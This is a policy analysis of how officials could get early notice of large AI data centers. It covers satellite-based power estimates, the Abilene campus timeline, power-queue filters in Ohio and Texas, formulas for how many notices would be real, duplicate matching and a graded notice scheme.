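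Researchers at Epoch AI usually start with a tip, according to the group's *Methodology*. For example, after reading in the New York Times that Amazon was building in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large patch of cleared ground, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. To distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse, they look for the combination of rows of cooling units, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Free, low-resolution images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are good enough to date land clearing, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better.

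The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates:

- computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from other equipment
- total site power = computer power × the ratio of total to computer power at peak

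Epoch usually sets the second ratio at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. At a Google data center in Omaha, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven towers with two fans each. The water flow in a permit document implied about 212 megawatts for the same site.

Most sites offer no such confirmation. Epoch estimates that its figure for computer power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time, so an estimate of 100 megawatts would usually mean between 71 and 140. The model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of other available figures, but Epoch had tuned the model on the same data, so errors at new sites could be larger. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for the building's size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

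Incomplete coverage is the bigger weakness for early notice. Epoch estimates that its database held 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database probably misses many sites below 100 megawatts, and it covers the United States far better than other countries. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips but have no obvious fans outside. Epoch also often cannot tell which company uses the computers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch does not explain in detail how to analyze the images, which would make its work harder for an inspectorate to reproduce.

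Epoch includes a planned data center only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of completion. This keeps out most placeholders, but it limits the outlook to two or three years. Projects can also stall after construction begins, as the second phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site did in January 2025.

### The Abilene campus from 2021 to 2026

Abilene's data center began as a plan for Bitcoin mining. In December 2021, the city and county approved a campus of about 800 acres for Lancium, a Texas energy technology company. It would start at 200 megawatts and could grow to more than a gigawatt, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021). Lancium planned to break ground in early 2022 but did not announce the groundbreaking until November (Lancium, 2022). The site's first substation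 also dates from 2022.

Land clearing for the AI project began later, on May 31, 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Seven weeks after that, Crusoe (2024), which develops the buildings, announced a 200-megawatt AI data center with plans to expand to 1.2 gigawatts. In October, Crusoe and its partners announced a $3.4 billion joint venture to fund the first phase.

The table shows how far ahead of September 26, 2025, when Epoch estimates Building 1 became fully operational, each sign appeared. The last two buildings opened about 13 months after Building 1, so each sign gave about 13 months' more warning of the complete campus.

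| Sign | Date | Months before Building 1 was running |
|---|---|---|
| Campus announced, for Bitcoin mining | December 2021 | 45 |
| Campus groundbreaking announced | November 2022 | 35 |
| Land clearing for the first two AI buildings | May 2024 | 16 |
| AI data center announced | July 2024 | 14 |
| Permit application for an on-site gas plant | January 2025 | 8 |
| Developer states that the full power supply is approved | March 2025 | 7 |
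| Cooling units in place at Building 1 | June 2025 | 3 |

The earliest sign gave the correct location and eventual size but the wrong purpose. An inspectorate that ignored Bitcoin mines would have dismissed it, while one that followed the site would have waited 29 months for any AI construction and might have recorded a false alarm.

The power approval appears late in the table because the table lists the date it became public. Lancium's *765 kV* (2025), a presentation filed with the Texas utility commission, describes 1,200 megawatts as "fully approved by AEP and ERCOT." Lancium must have requested the power earlier, so an agency with access to the utility's records would have had more warning than the public.

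The permit for the gas plant also followed the land clearing, by about seven months. Permits do not always come before construction, at least for equipment that a developer adds later. Lancium gave the plant's capacity as 360 megawatts, less than a third of the planned supply, so an estimate of the campus's power supply based only on the turbines would have been far too low.

Oracle, the cloud company that owns the chips, began installing racks of computers in June 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe energizes Abilene data center online with Oracle and NVIDIA GB200 racks*. Part of the first building therefore probably had power by that summer, in line with the forecast by Crusoe (2025) that energization would come in the first half of the year. Epoch then followed the buildings as they opened:

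| Estimated date | Buildings running | Power for computers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Crusoe's announcement and a satellite image |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | Completion date in a state filing, and images |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | Images and a post by Oracle |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | Comparison with Building 3 |

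The evidence for the last row is the weakest. Epoch judged that Building 8 in March 2026 looked roughly like Building 3 in September 2025, and assumed it would also open seven months later. That assumes Building 3 opens in April, but Epoch's own timeline puts the opening in late May. Using the later date would move Building 8's opening to late November. Kern notes that Oracle has not confirmed either.

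The estimate of the campus's size is firmer. Epoch compared six sources, including the substations, cooling units and chips, which gave between 139 and 190 megawatts of total power per building, and settled on 147. Eight such buildings would need about 1.18 gigawatts, close to the 1.2 gigawatts that Crusoe had announced.

Crusoe had expected to finish the last six of the campus's eight buildings by mid-2026, but only four of the eight were running by then. An official who compared the campus with its announced schedule that July would have concluded that half of it was missing. Satellite images would have shown that the other four buildings already had roofs.

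Satellite images of the Abilene campus could not have shown who the computers were for. Oracle originally planned to lease the site and rent it to Microsoft, which would provide it to OpenAI, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus*. By the time the campus opened, OpenAI was using it through Oracle. In March 2025, when construction was well under way, the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) said not all the companies involved had made a formal announcement.

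OpenAI and Oracle had planned to expand onto the site next door, Nvidia and Meta reportedly showed interest in it, and Microsoft eventually took it, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. Land clearing started in November 2025, and Epoch expects the first building to be running in September 2027, based on a completion date in a regulatory filing. An inspectorate that counted OpenAI's withdrawal as a cancellation would have stopped tracking a data center that was still going ahead.

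Abilene may have been faster than most because Lancium already had the land and a substation. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Anyone who waits for land clearing can therefore expect somewhat more than a year of warning at many of the most important sites, which is still longer than the six months in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal.

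### Pennsylvania's missing permits

Pennsylvania offers a rare comparison between announced projects and permits. *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026), which Governor Josh Shapiro signed on August 18, 2026, cites reports of more than 100 proposed data centers, but the state's environmental department had received permit applications related to only 20. At most a fifth of the proposals had therefore reached that stage.

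The order describes most of the proposals as speculative, with no identified end user. An official in the governor's office also told Reuters that most had neither a power source nor a customer. These statements support the view that many are placeholders, but the permit count cannot prove it, because some of the 80 or more projects without applications may still be at an early stage. A developer needs a fairly settled design before it can say how many generators it will install, and it has little reason to pay for that design while it waits for a load study or a tenant.

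The order will also make an issued permit better evidence of a real project, but the permit will arrive later. *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Makes Consent Agreements Key*, by Bockis, Dixon and Witmer, explains that the department will issue permits for data centers above 25 megawatts only after the developer has all its local zoning and land development approvals. Developers can sign an agreement to meet the governor's standards on energy costs, the environment and transparency. If they don't, the department will not begin its review until they have those approvals and any water permits they need.

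Other parts of the order could provide earlier notice. A developer that wants the faster review must describe its project to the department, give notice that it intends to meet the standards, and attend a meeting before it files any new application. The department must publish a map with permit information for every proposed data center that it or the state's tax department knows about. Agencies under the governor may no longer sign non-disclosure agreements for data center projects, but the ban does not cover private utilities.

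### Permits and construction in Texas

A permit may also be missing because the state has paused permitting. In September 2026, Governor Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing air and other permits for data centers during the state's audit. TCEQ resumed normal review on November 16, according to Kern, so a project without a permit in October might have been ready to build.

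Pending applications would have been a better guide during the freeze. TCEQ publishes a list of them that gives each one's applicant, facility and date received. But a copy produced on October 13 contained data last updated on August 28, more than six weeks earlier.

Local permits are also more informative in some places than in others. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted at least 248 planned data centers in the state and found that developers intended to build about half in unincorporated areas, where local governments have limited power to regulate them. A missing zoning approval in those areas is therefore little evidence that a project is speculative.

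A permit also does not guarantee construction. Pacifico Energy says TCEQ has authorized it to build 7.65 gigawatts of gas-fired generation on a single West Texas ranch (Hester, 2026). That is almost two-fifths of the total power capacity of the 96 data centers in Epoch's database. Another developer received approval for 90 turbines near Amarillo and applied for a further five gigawatts a month later. An air permit does not require either developer to build everything it has described, though both may do so. An inspectorate could use the permit to find the ranch, then watch for foundations and turbines.

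Construction counts avoid this problem. On November 9, 2026, Cleanview's *Data centers in Texas* listed 119 buildings under construction on 52 campuses, and another 126 planned campuses. Cleanview starts from public records such as air permits, rezonings and utility filings, and uses satellite images to confirm that work has begun. If developers completed every phase, the ten largest campuses under construction would have a combined capacity of 16 gigawatts, including 6.4 gigawatts at Nexus Hubbard.

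These figures set a rough upper limit on how much of the Texas queue has reached construction. The tenth-largest campus has a planned capacity of 840 megawatts, so the 42 smaller campuses can add at most about 35 gigawatts. All 52 would then total 51 gigawatts, or 11 percent of the 474 gigawatts in ERCOT's queue. The true share is probably much lower, because most of the 42 must be below 840 megawatts and some projects under construction will generate their own power. However, Cleanview may have missed some sites, which would raise the share.

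The remaining 89 percent or more is not all false, because many of the requests are too recent for construction to have started. The full build-out figures also include later phases that developers may never start. Those phases probably explain much of the difference between these figures and Cushman & Wakefield's estimate of 4.7 gigawatts under construction in Texas.

Cleanview's count includes Bitcoin mines and ordinary cloud data centers, and the company doesn't label sites as AI because most new campuses can do both AI and other work. Its figures can also be out of date. In November it still listed Abilene with 300 megawatts in operation, about what two buildings would use, although Oracle had said two months earlier that six were ready. An inspectorate that relied on that entry would have known where the data center was but underestimated its working capacity by roughly two-thirds.

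## Separating real projects from placeholders in an early-notice rule

Power requests can give officials years of notice about a data center, but most of them are false alarms. Cleared land is a far more reliable sign but gives little more than a year of notice. An early-notice rule can use both if officials open a file when a developer requests power and wait for stronger evidence, such as cleared land, before they send anyone to the site.

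Officials writing such a rule would need to know how well each filter separates real projects from placeholders. The table compares the filters that utilities and governments have used or proposed, along with two later signs of progress, permits and construction.

| Case | Filter | Cost to the developer | Before and after | What the drop proves | Warning left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio, 2025 | Site control and a paid load study | $10,000 to $100,000 per site | 30 → 13.0 GW | Many inquiries were not worth a small fee | More than 4 years |
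| AEP Ohio, 2026 | Signed service agreement | Up to 12 years of minimum bills, plus collateral | 13.0 → 5.6 GW | Many developers rejected the terms or dates, and some were probably serious | About 4 years |
| Exelon, 2026 | Advanced design or a signed agreement | About $250,000 per MW for signed projects | 18 → 11 GW | Little, since Exelon may have changed the category | Unknown |
| Texas, 2026 | Grid study, land and security | Usually $50,000 per MW | Over 490 → 192 GW | Mostly which projects had a study in time | 16 months or more for studied loads |
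| US power plants | Signed connection agreement | A share of grid upgrades | 19% of requests built → 49% of signed projects built | A signature is good evidence, but many signed projects still fail | 35 months (median) |
| Pennsylvania, 2026 | Permit application | A fairly settled design | Over 100 proposals → 20 | Little, since the others may be at an early stage | Unknown |
| Texas, 2026 | Construction under way | Land, equipment and building work | 474 → at most 51 GW | Little about the rest, since many requests are recent | About 16 months at Abilene |
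| Britain | Proposed fee, forfeited on leaving | £237,500 to £712,500 per MW | 73 GW, fee not yet in force | Nothing yet | Unknown |
| Ireland | New generation for each site | A power plant and renewable projects | Unknown | Nothing yet | Unknown |
| Japan | Proposed loss of unused capacity | The capacity itself | Not yet in force | Nothing yet | None, since it applies after opening |

Only the power-plant figures are based on known outcomes. In the other cases, the drop shows how many requests left, but nobody knows yet how many of the remaining projects will open.

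### Why Texas kept so much more than Ohio

AEP Ohio was left with 5.6 gigawatts of requests and Texas with 192, about 34 times as much. Texas started with about 16 times as much, and the remaining factor of two arises because it kept 39 percent of its requested power while AEP Ohio kept 19 percent.

Most of this difference probably comes from timing. AEP Ohio still had 43 percent before anyone had to sign a contract, and Texas developers have not reached that point. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) gives June 2027 as the planned deadline for them to post security for their projects and prove they have the site control needed to build.

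The deposit of $50,000 per megawatt seems to have removed few projects. Vegas (2026) counted 274 gigawatts of projects without a qualifying grid study in *ERCOT Update*, a presentation to state lawmakers. Another 20 gigawatts lacked a dynamic model, which simulates how a site's equipment responds to disturbances on the grid. Missing studies accounted for 93 percent of the power that ERCOT excluded at that stage, and a larger deposit would not have fixed that.

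Vegas counted 205 gigawatts as eligible on July 28, based only on studies and models. By September, after most developers' deposits were due, the total was 6 percent lower. The two lists differ, since the number of projects rose from 326 to 362. Still, if the deposit had deterred many developers, the total should have fallen much further.

AEP Ohio's contract put far more money at risk than the deposit in Texas, which was $25 million for a 500-megawatt site. Terms like AEP Ohio's could add $50 million to the first-year costs of a site that size, based on scaling up Enverus's estimate for a 100-megawatt site, and the contract runs for up to 12 years.

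Before they had to sign, Ohio developers also knew when they could expect power. Texas developers were due to learn their yearly allocations by April 9, 2027. In August, ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) left that deadline in place because ERCOT did not yet know how the governor's audit would affect the study. If developers then sign for 43 percent of the power, as they did in Ohio, about 83 gigawatts will remain, almost as much as the record demand on the whole Texas grid.

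In June, Enverus predicted that ERCOT would admit 55 projects with 21.7 gigawatts (Haubert 2026, *ERCOT Large Load*). ERCOT provisionally admitted nearly nine times that much power. Enverus had called the entry tests stringent, but they were easier to pass than it expected. Its forecast covered only 197 projects, so at least 165 of the admitted projects were not on its list, although some of those may be factories or sites that already have power. An inspectorate that relied on private trackers could also miss projects.

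### How many notices would be real

The share of notices that are real depends on three quantities:

- p is the share of power requests that end in a data center at that site;
- s is the share of those real requests that pass the filter;
- f is the share of placeholders that also pass.

Among all requests, a fraction ps is real and passes the filter, while a fraction (1 − p)f passes but is never built. Therefore:

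share of notices that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Assume that p is 0.23, s is 0.9 and f is 0.2. The value of p is Wood Mackenzie's "high confidence" share of US requests, which is not a completion rate. Nobody seems to have measured s or f for data centers. For simplicity, the example also treats failed honest projects as placeholders.

Out of 1,000 requests, 230 are then real. The filter passes 207 of these and 154 of the 770 placeholders. Officials receive 361 notices, about 57 percent of which are for real projects, and miss 23 of the 230 real projects, or 10 percent. Without the filter, they would receive all 1,000 requests, and only 23 percent would be real.

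The next table keeps s at 0.9 and varies the other two assumptions. Two values for p, 8 percent and 13 percent, are the shares of requested power plant capacity that developers completed in New York and nationally. The 50 percent value is close to the completion rate for power plants with signed agreements.

| Share of requests that are real (p) | Filter passes 5% of placeholders | Filter passes 20% | Filter passes 50% |
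|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 61% of notices are real | 28% | 14% |
| 13% | 73% | 40% | 21% |
| 23% | 84% | 57% | 35% |
| 50% | 95% | 82% | 64% |

A weak filter produces the largest share of false alarms when few requests are real. If 8 percent of requests are real and the filter passes half of the placeholders, about six in seven notices are false alarms. The remaining one-in-seven chance that a notice is real is below the one-in-five chance that justified an international inspection in the earlier example, but it would easily justify a desk check.

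The filter misses 10 percent of real projects in every cell, because that figure depends only on s. A stricter test can lower s as well as f. By the rough upper estimate from Japan, a land test at the time of application could turn away a third of real projects. With p at 0.23 and f still at 0.2, only half of the notices would then be for real projects. Many of the missing projects might reappear once their developers bought land, but the warning would be shorter.

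The power-plant record gives some support for setting f near 0.2. Developers completed 19 percent of all requests and 49 percent of projects with signed agreements. Every completed plant needed an agreement, so s was 1. f must then be about 0.24 for the formula to turn 19 percent into 49 percent. This is only a rough check because the two percentages come from different samples. A data center contract could also be a better or worse filter than a power plant's agreement.

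The size of the drop in requested megawatts doesn't show how well a filter separates real projects from placeholders. In Ohio, 19 percent of the original megawatts remained, so ps + (1 − p)f must equal 0.19, where p is the share of the original megawatts that was real, s is the share of real megawatts kept, and f is the share of placeholder megawatts kept. Many combinations give that total. If AEP Ohio kept 90 percent of the real megawatts and 13 percent of the original interest was real, about 62 percent of what remains is real. If only 5 percent was real, the figure falls to 24 percent. If 23 percent was real, AEP Ohio must have lost at least 18 percent of the real megawatts, because the original real total would exceed the megawatts that were signed.

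ERCOT has faced the same difficulty in its own forecasts. It considered discounting requests by a historical "realization rate," the share of expected data centers and cryptocurrency mines that actually started drawing power. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that ERCOT decided projects qualified for Batch Zero were a firmer basis for planning. An inspectorate should also avoid applying one national value of p everywhere. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that under the old Texas process, a company could join the queue by filling out an information form. The British queue consists of contracted connections, so a larger share of it is probably real.

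### Duplicates need their own test

A filter that catches land brokers may miss duplicates from a serious company. If the company files several requests for one data center, at most one of them can be built, so four strong requests for the same project produce at least three false alarms.

Duplicates can sharply reduce the share of notices that are real. In the 1,000-request example, suppose that 200 of the 770 placeholders are duplicates from serious developers and that, like real projects, 90 percent of them pass. The other 570 still pass at a rate of 20 percent. Officials would then receive 501 notices, of which 41 percent are real. If they could match all 180 surviving duplicates to the right projects, they would have 321 files, and 64 percent would be for data centers that get built.

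Utilities and mapmakers usually organize their records by place, which does little to expose duplicates because they are at different sites. Comparing locations can reveal two brokers with options on the same field, or one parcel on the border between two utilities. It can also mislead, because two requests at one address may be successive phases of a single campus.

Officials would do better to compare each request's ultimate owner, end customer, size and planned energization date. They would start by tracing each applicant to the company that controls it. AEP Ohio already has a reason to do this, because its tariff adds up the new loads of affiliated companies when it calculates their minimum charges. Officials could then look for requests with similar sizes and dates from the same owner or for the same customer. The Texas disclosure rule suggests reasonable margins of 20 percent for size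 and a year for timing.

Size and date alone can't reliably identify duplicate requests, because too many unrelated projects have similar ones. HPPR's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reports more than 1,800 projects in the Texas queue, which makes about 1.6 million possible pairs. If one in 100 unrelated pairs had a similar size and date, the search would produce about 16,000 false matches.

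Since a shared owner does not prove duplication either, officials would have to ask, as Texas does, whether approval of one request would lead the company to drop another. If so, they could group the requests and expect one data center. They still would not know which site to inspect, but they would avoid counting four data centers.

Matching requests by owner fails when rival developers seek the same tenant, because the developers have no common owner. The tenant's name would connect their requests, but developers may not know it or may be bidding for several tenants at once. Officials could also ask the tenants. Relatively few companies rent data centers of several hundred megawatts, and each should know how much capacity it wants in a region and which developers it has asked for bids. If a technology company reported that it needed 500 megawatts and had asked four developers for bids,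 officials could group the four requests until the company chose a developer.

This would not work for developers that build first and look for a tenant later. Their requests might compete for a customer that has not yet decided to expand, so they could not be matched to any list. The register could mark such requests as having no tenant and assign them a lower estimated chance of completion.

### Matching records that must stay confidential

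Companies have tried to narrow these questions. In ERCOT's *PGRR Comments* (2026), a filing on the Texas rules, a commenter edited the draft to limit the question about similar requests to Texas, in line with Senate Bill 6, and to restrict the competitively sensitive information ERCOT could demand. Checking for similar requests across states or countries would need a different legal basis and a way to keep the answers confidential.

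The simplest arrangement is to give all the records to one trusted body, which compares them and tells each government only about its own matches. Companies might cooperate if that body promised secrecy, as most did with ERCOT's survey. But a single database would be valuable to spies and competitors, and rival governments might not agree on who should hold it.

Governments could share codes instead of owners' names. Each would run an owner's registration number through a keyed hash, a calculation that turns the same input into the same meaningless string every time. If two agencies got the same string, they would know they were dealing with the same owner. But only a few dozen companies build very large data centers, so anyone with the key could calculate all their codes and identify the owners on the list. To prevent this, an independent body would have to hold the key, or several governments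 could each hold part of it.

With a cryptographic method called private set intersection, two agencies can run a joint calculation on their encrypted lists and learn which entries appear on both without seeing the rest. The basic method needs exact matches, so the agencies would have to sort sizes and dates into ranges, such as 400 to 600 megawatts and 2029 to 2030. They would also have to enter each project in the neighboring ranges, or a 390-megawatt request would not match a 410-megawatt one.

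Secrecy methods cannot correct bad records. If a company files under one owner's name in London and another's in Dublin, the codes for the two filings will differ, so each government would first have to trace ownership, as Ofgem did with the British company register.

Some utilities already share some of the data needed to find duplicate requests. For its 2025 load studies, AEP Ohio (2025) added the new large loads of neighboring transmission owners, including Duke and AES, to its model of the grid. Those records show how much power each site needs and where. If utilities also exchanged a code identifying each site's owner, the engineers running these studies could flag possible duplicates.

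### A graded notice

Officials could use these tests in a notice with three levels. No government seems to have tried this, so the thresholds below are suggestions.

| Level | What puts a project there | What officials do | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential register | A power request of at least 25 MW, or an application to build on-site generation for a data center | Record it and search for duplicates | It lapses if the developer does not renew it each year |
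| Watch list | Site control and a paid load study, with similar requests disclosed | Check land records, question the developer and order satellite images | It returns to the register if the developer loses the land or leaves the queue |
| Alert | Two independent signs of commitment | Ask who will use the computers and plan an inspection | Officials confirm that the site has opened or that the project has ended |

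The register has to cover fairly small sites. Weber reports that 214 of the 461 data centers ERCOT planned to survey had requested between 25 and 75 megawatts. A register that copied the 75-megawatt cut-off in Texas law would have left out almost half of those data centers. Even a 25-megawatt cut-off would miss the smaller clusters that the draft treaty covers, so inspectors would still need records of chip sales.

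For each entry, the utility would supply the location, size and planned date. The developer would name its ultimate owner and any end customer, and list similar requests anywhere in the world. Neither would have to judge whether the project was "planned," a term the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal left undefined.

Annual renewal would clear out forgotten requests and give officials corrected sizes and dates, but it could also discourage honest updates. Developers in Texas fear that sending ERCOT new technical models could trigger a restudy and put their connection at risk, according to S&P Global. The inspectorate should therefore keep its register separate from the utility's queue, so that a developer can report a smaller building or a later date without losing its place. It should also keep lapsed entries on file in case a project returns under another name.

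Texas regulators have already proposed tests that would suit the watch list. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) suggested excluding phantom load from ERCOT's demand forecast by counting a project only if it had a signed agreement or a letter from an officer of the utility. The letter would have to be backed by financial commitments, evidence of site control and disclosure of duplicate requests. An inspectorate could accept slightly weaker evidence, because a wrong entry on its watch list would waste a few hours of desk work, whereas a wrong entry in a forecast can lead a utility to build a power line.

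An alert should be based on signs that do not share a weakness. A signed service agreement and a satellite image of foundations would qualify, because one comes from the utility and the other shows work on the ground. A binding tenant contract and a building permit would also qualify if officials confirmed both with someone other than the developer. A developer's press release and sworn statement would not, because both come from the developer.

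The formula shows why independence matters. In the original example, 57 percent of the requests that pass the first filter are real. Suppose the second sign also appears for 90 percent of real projects and 20 percent of placeholders. If the two signs are independent, 86 percent of alerts will be real. But if the same placeholders show both signs, because their owner can afford anything officials ask for, requiring the second sign removes only real projects, and the real share of alerts falls to about 55 percent.

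If an alert requires two signs, only 81 percent of real projects would produce one by that point. The rest would stay on the watch list or the register until more evidence arrived, so they would not necessarily be missed. This is the main advantage of a graded notice over a single cut-off, which forces officials to accept either a large number of false alarms or the loss of real projects.

The level also determines how much warning officials get. A site could appear on the register more than five years before it opens. If a developer signs a contract four years before opening and clears the land 16 months before, an alert based on those two signs comes 16 months before opening. A tenant contract or a permit between those dates would trigger the alert earlier.

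### Delayed projects

A late project can look like an abandoned one, and an annual renewal rule might remove it. Much of the delay will come from grid operators. Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process* describes an earlier version of the Texas plan, which would have required developers to sign and meet the security and land tests by March 1, 2027. ERCOT later moved that step to June. Officials who had based their deadlines on the March date would have marked every project as overdue.

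The inspectorate could instead work backward from each site's current energization date. For example, a site in Ohio might have signed in January 2026 and expect power in late 2031. If construction takes between one and 3.6 years, work could start as early as spring 2028 or as late as autumn 2030. An empty field in 2027 is therefore almost no evidence of whether the project is real. If the field is still empty in early 2031, the project will at least be late, and the developer should explain why.

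### Speculators with plenty of money

Powell and colleagues suggest pairing higher deposits with proof of readiness, such as site control, because large customers are generally less sensitive to price than power-plant developers. Requiring land helps screen out brokers, but a wealthy company can still buy land, pay for studies and post security for more sites than it needs.

A commitment is harder to fake if a company can use it only once. A tenant that needs one data center should sign only one binding contract, so officials can compare its contracts with its stated need. They could also track each company's record. If a developer had built one of its last five watched sites, officials could initially give its next request a 20 percent chance of being built, instead of using the national average. This would reward companies that withdraw early and report honestly, but a new shell company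 would have no record unless officials had traced its owner.

Texas drafted a rule under which a customer would get back all of its remaining security only after running at its contracted peak demand for five years, according to Foley & Lardner. Such a rule would discourage companies from requesting more power than they need, but it would do little to identify placeholders in advance, because the five years begin after the site has opened and reached full demand.

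### Projects that never ask for grid power

A data center with its own power plant may never enter a utility's queue. In April 2026, President Trump announced a 10-gigawatt data center, more than eight times the size of the Abilene campus. His administration said it would run entirely on new natural gas plants (WYSU, 2026). That project was public, but a company that quietly built a smaller one could escape any rule based only on power requests.

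This is why the register also needs to accept applications for on-site generation. The data center's developer should have to report the project, wherever its power comes from. Officials could then check the reports against air permits, new gas pipelines and turbine orders. These signs may come late, as the gas plant's permit application did at Abilene. For sites that avoid the grid, officials should expect less warning and rely more on satellite images and chip shipments.

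### A real site among many placeholders

Most placeholders within one country exist because companies want to make money, but a government could also create them to mislead a rival state. If it declared 100 planned sites, built at one and let the other 99 lapse, only about 4 percent of the projects that pass the filter would be real, given the earlier values for s and f. If the government also controlled the utilities and permit offices, it could give all 100 sites convincing contracts and permits, which would make the filter useless and lower the share to 1 percent.

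An international early-notice rule should require at least one piece of evidence that a project is real that the host government cannot issue itself, such as a satellite image or a visit by foreign inspectors. Photographing 100 known locations is not difficult for a country with satellites. A government that wanted to hide a data center would probably do better to leave it off the register, since declaring it would show rivals where to look.

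The bigger danger is that false declarations use up inspections. The parties could limit how many unbuilt sites each country may have declared at once, based on how many of its earlier declared sites it had completed. Inspectors could also choose sites at random. If they visited 10 of the 100 sites each quarter, they would have a 72 percent chance of reaching the real one within three years, assuming each quarter's draw was independent. They might still see only a field if they arrived before construction began.

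The host government could also announce that it had canceled the real site and then keep building. Cancellation should end the duty to renew an entry, but inspectors should keep checking satellite images of the land for at least as long as a data center takes to build.
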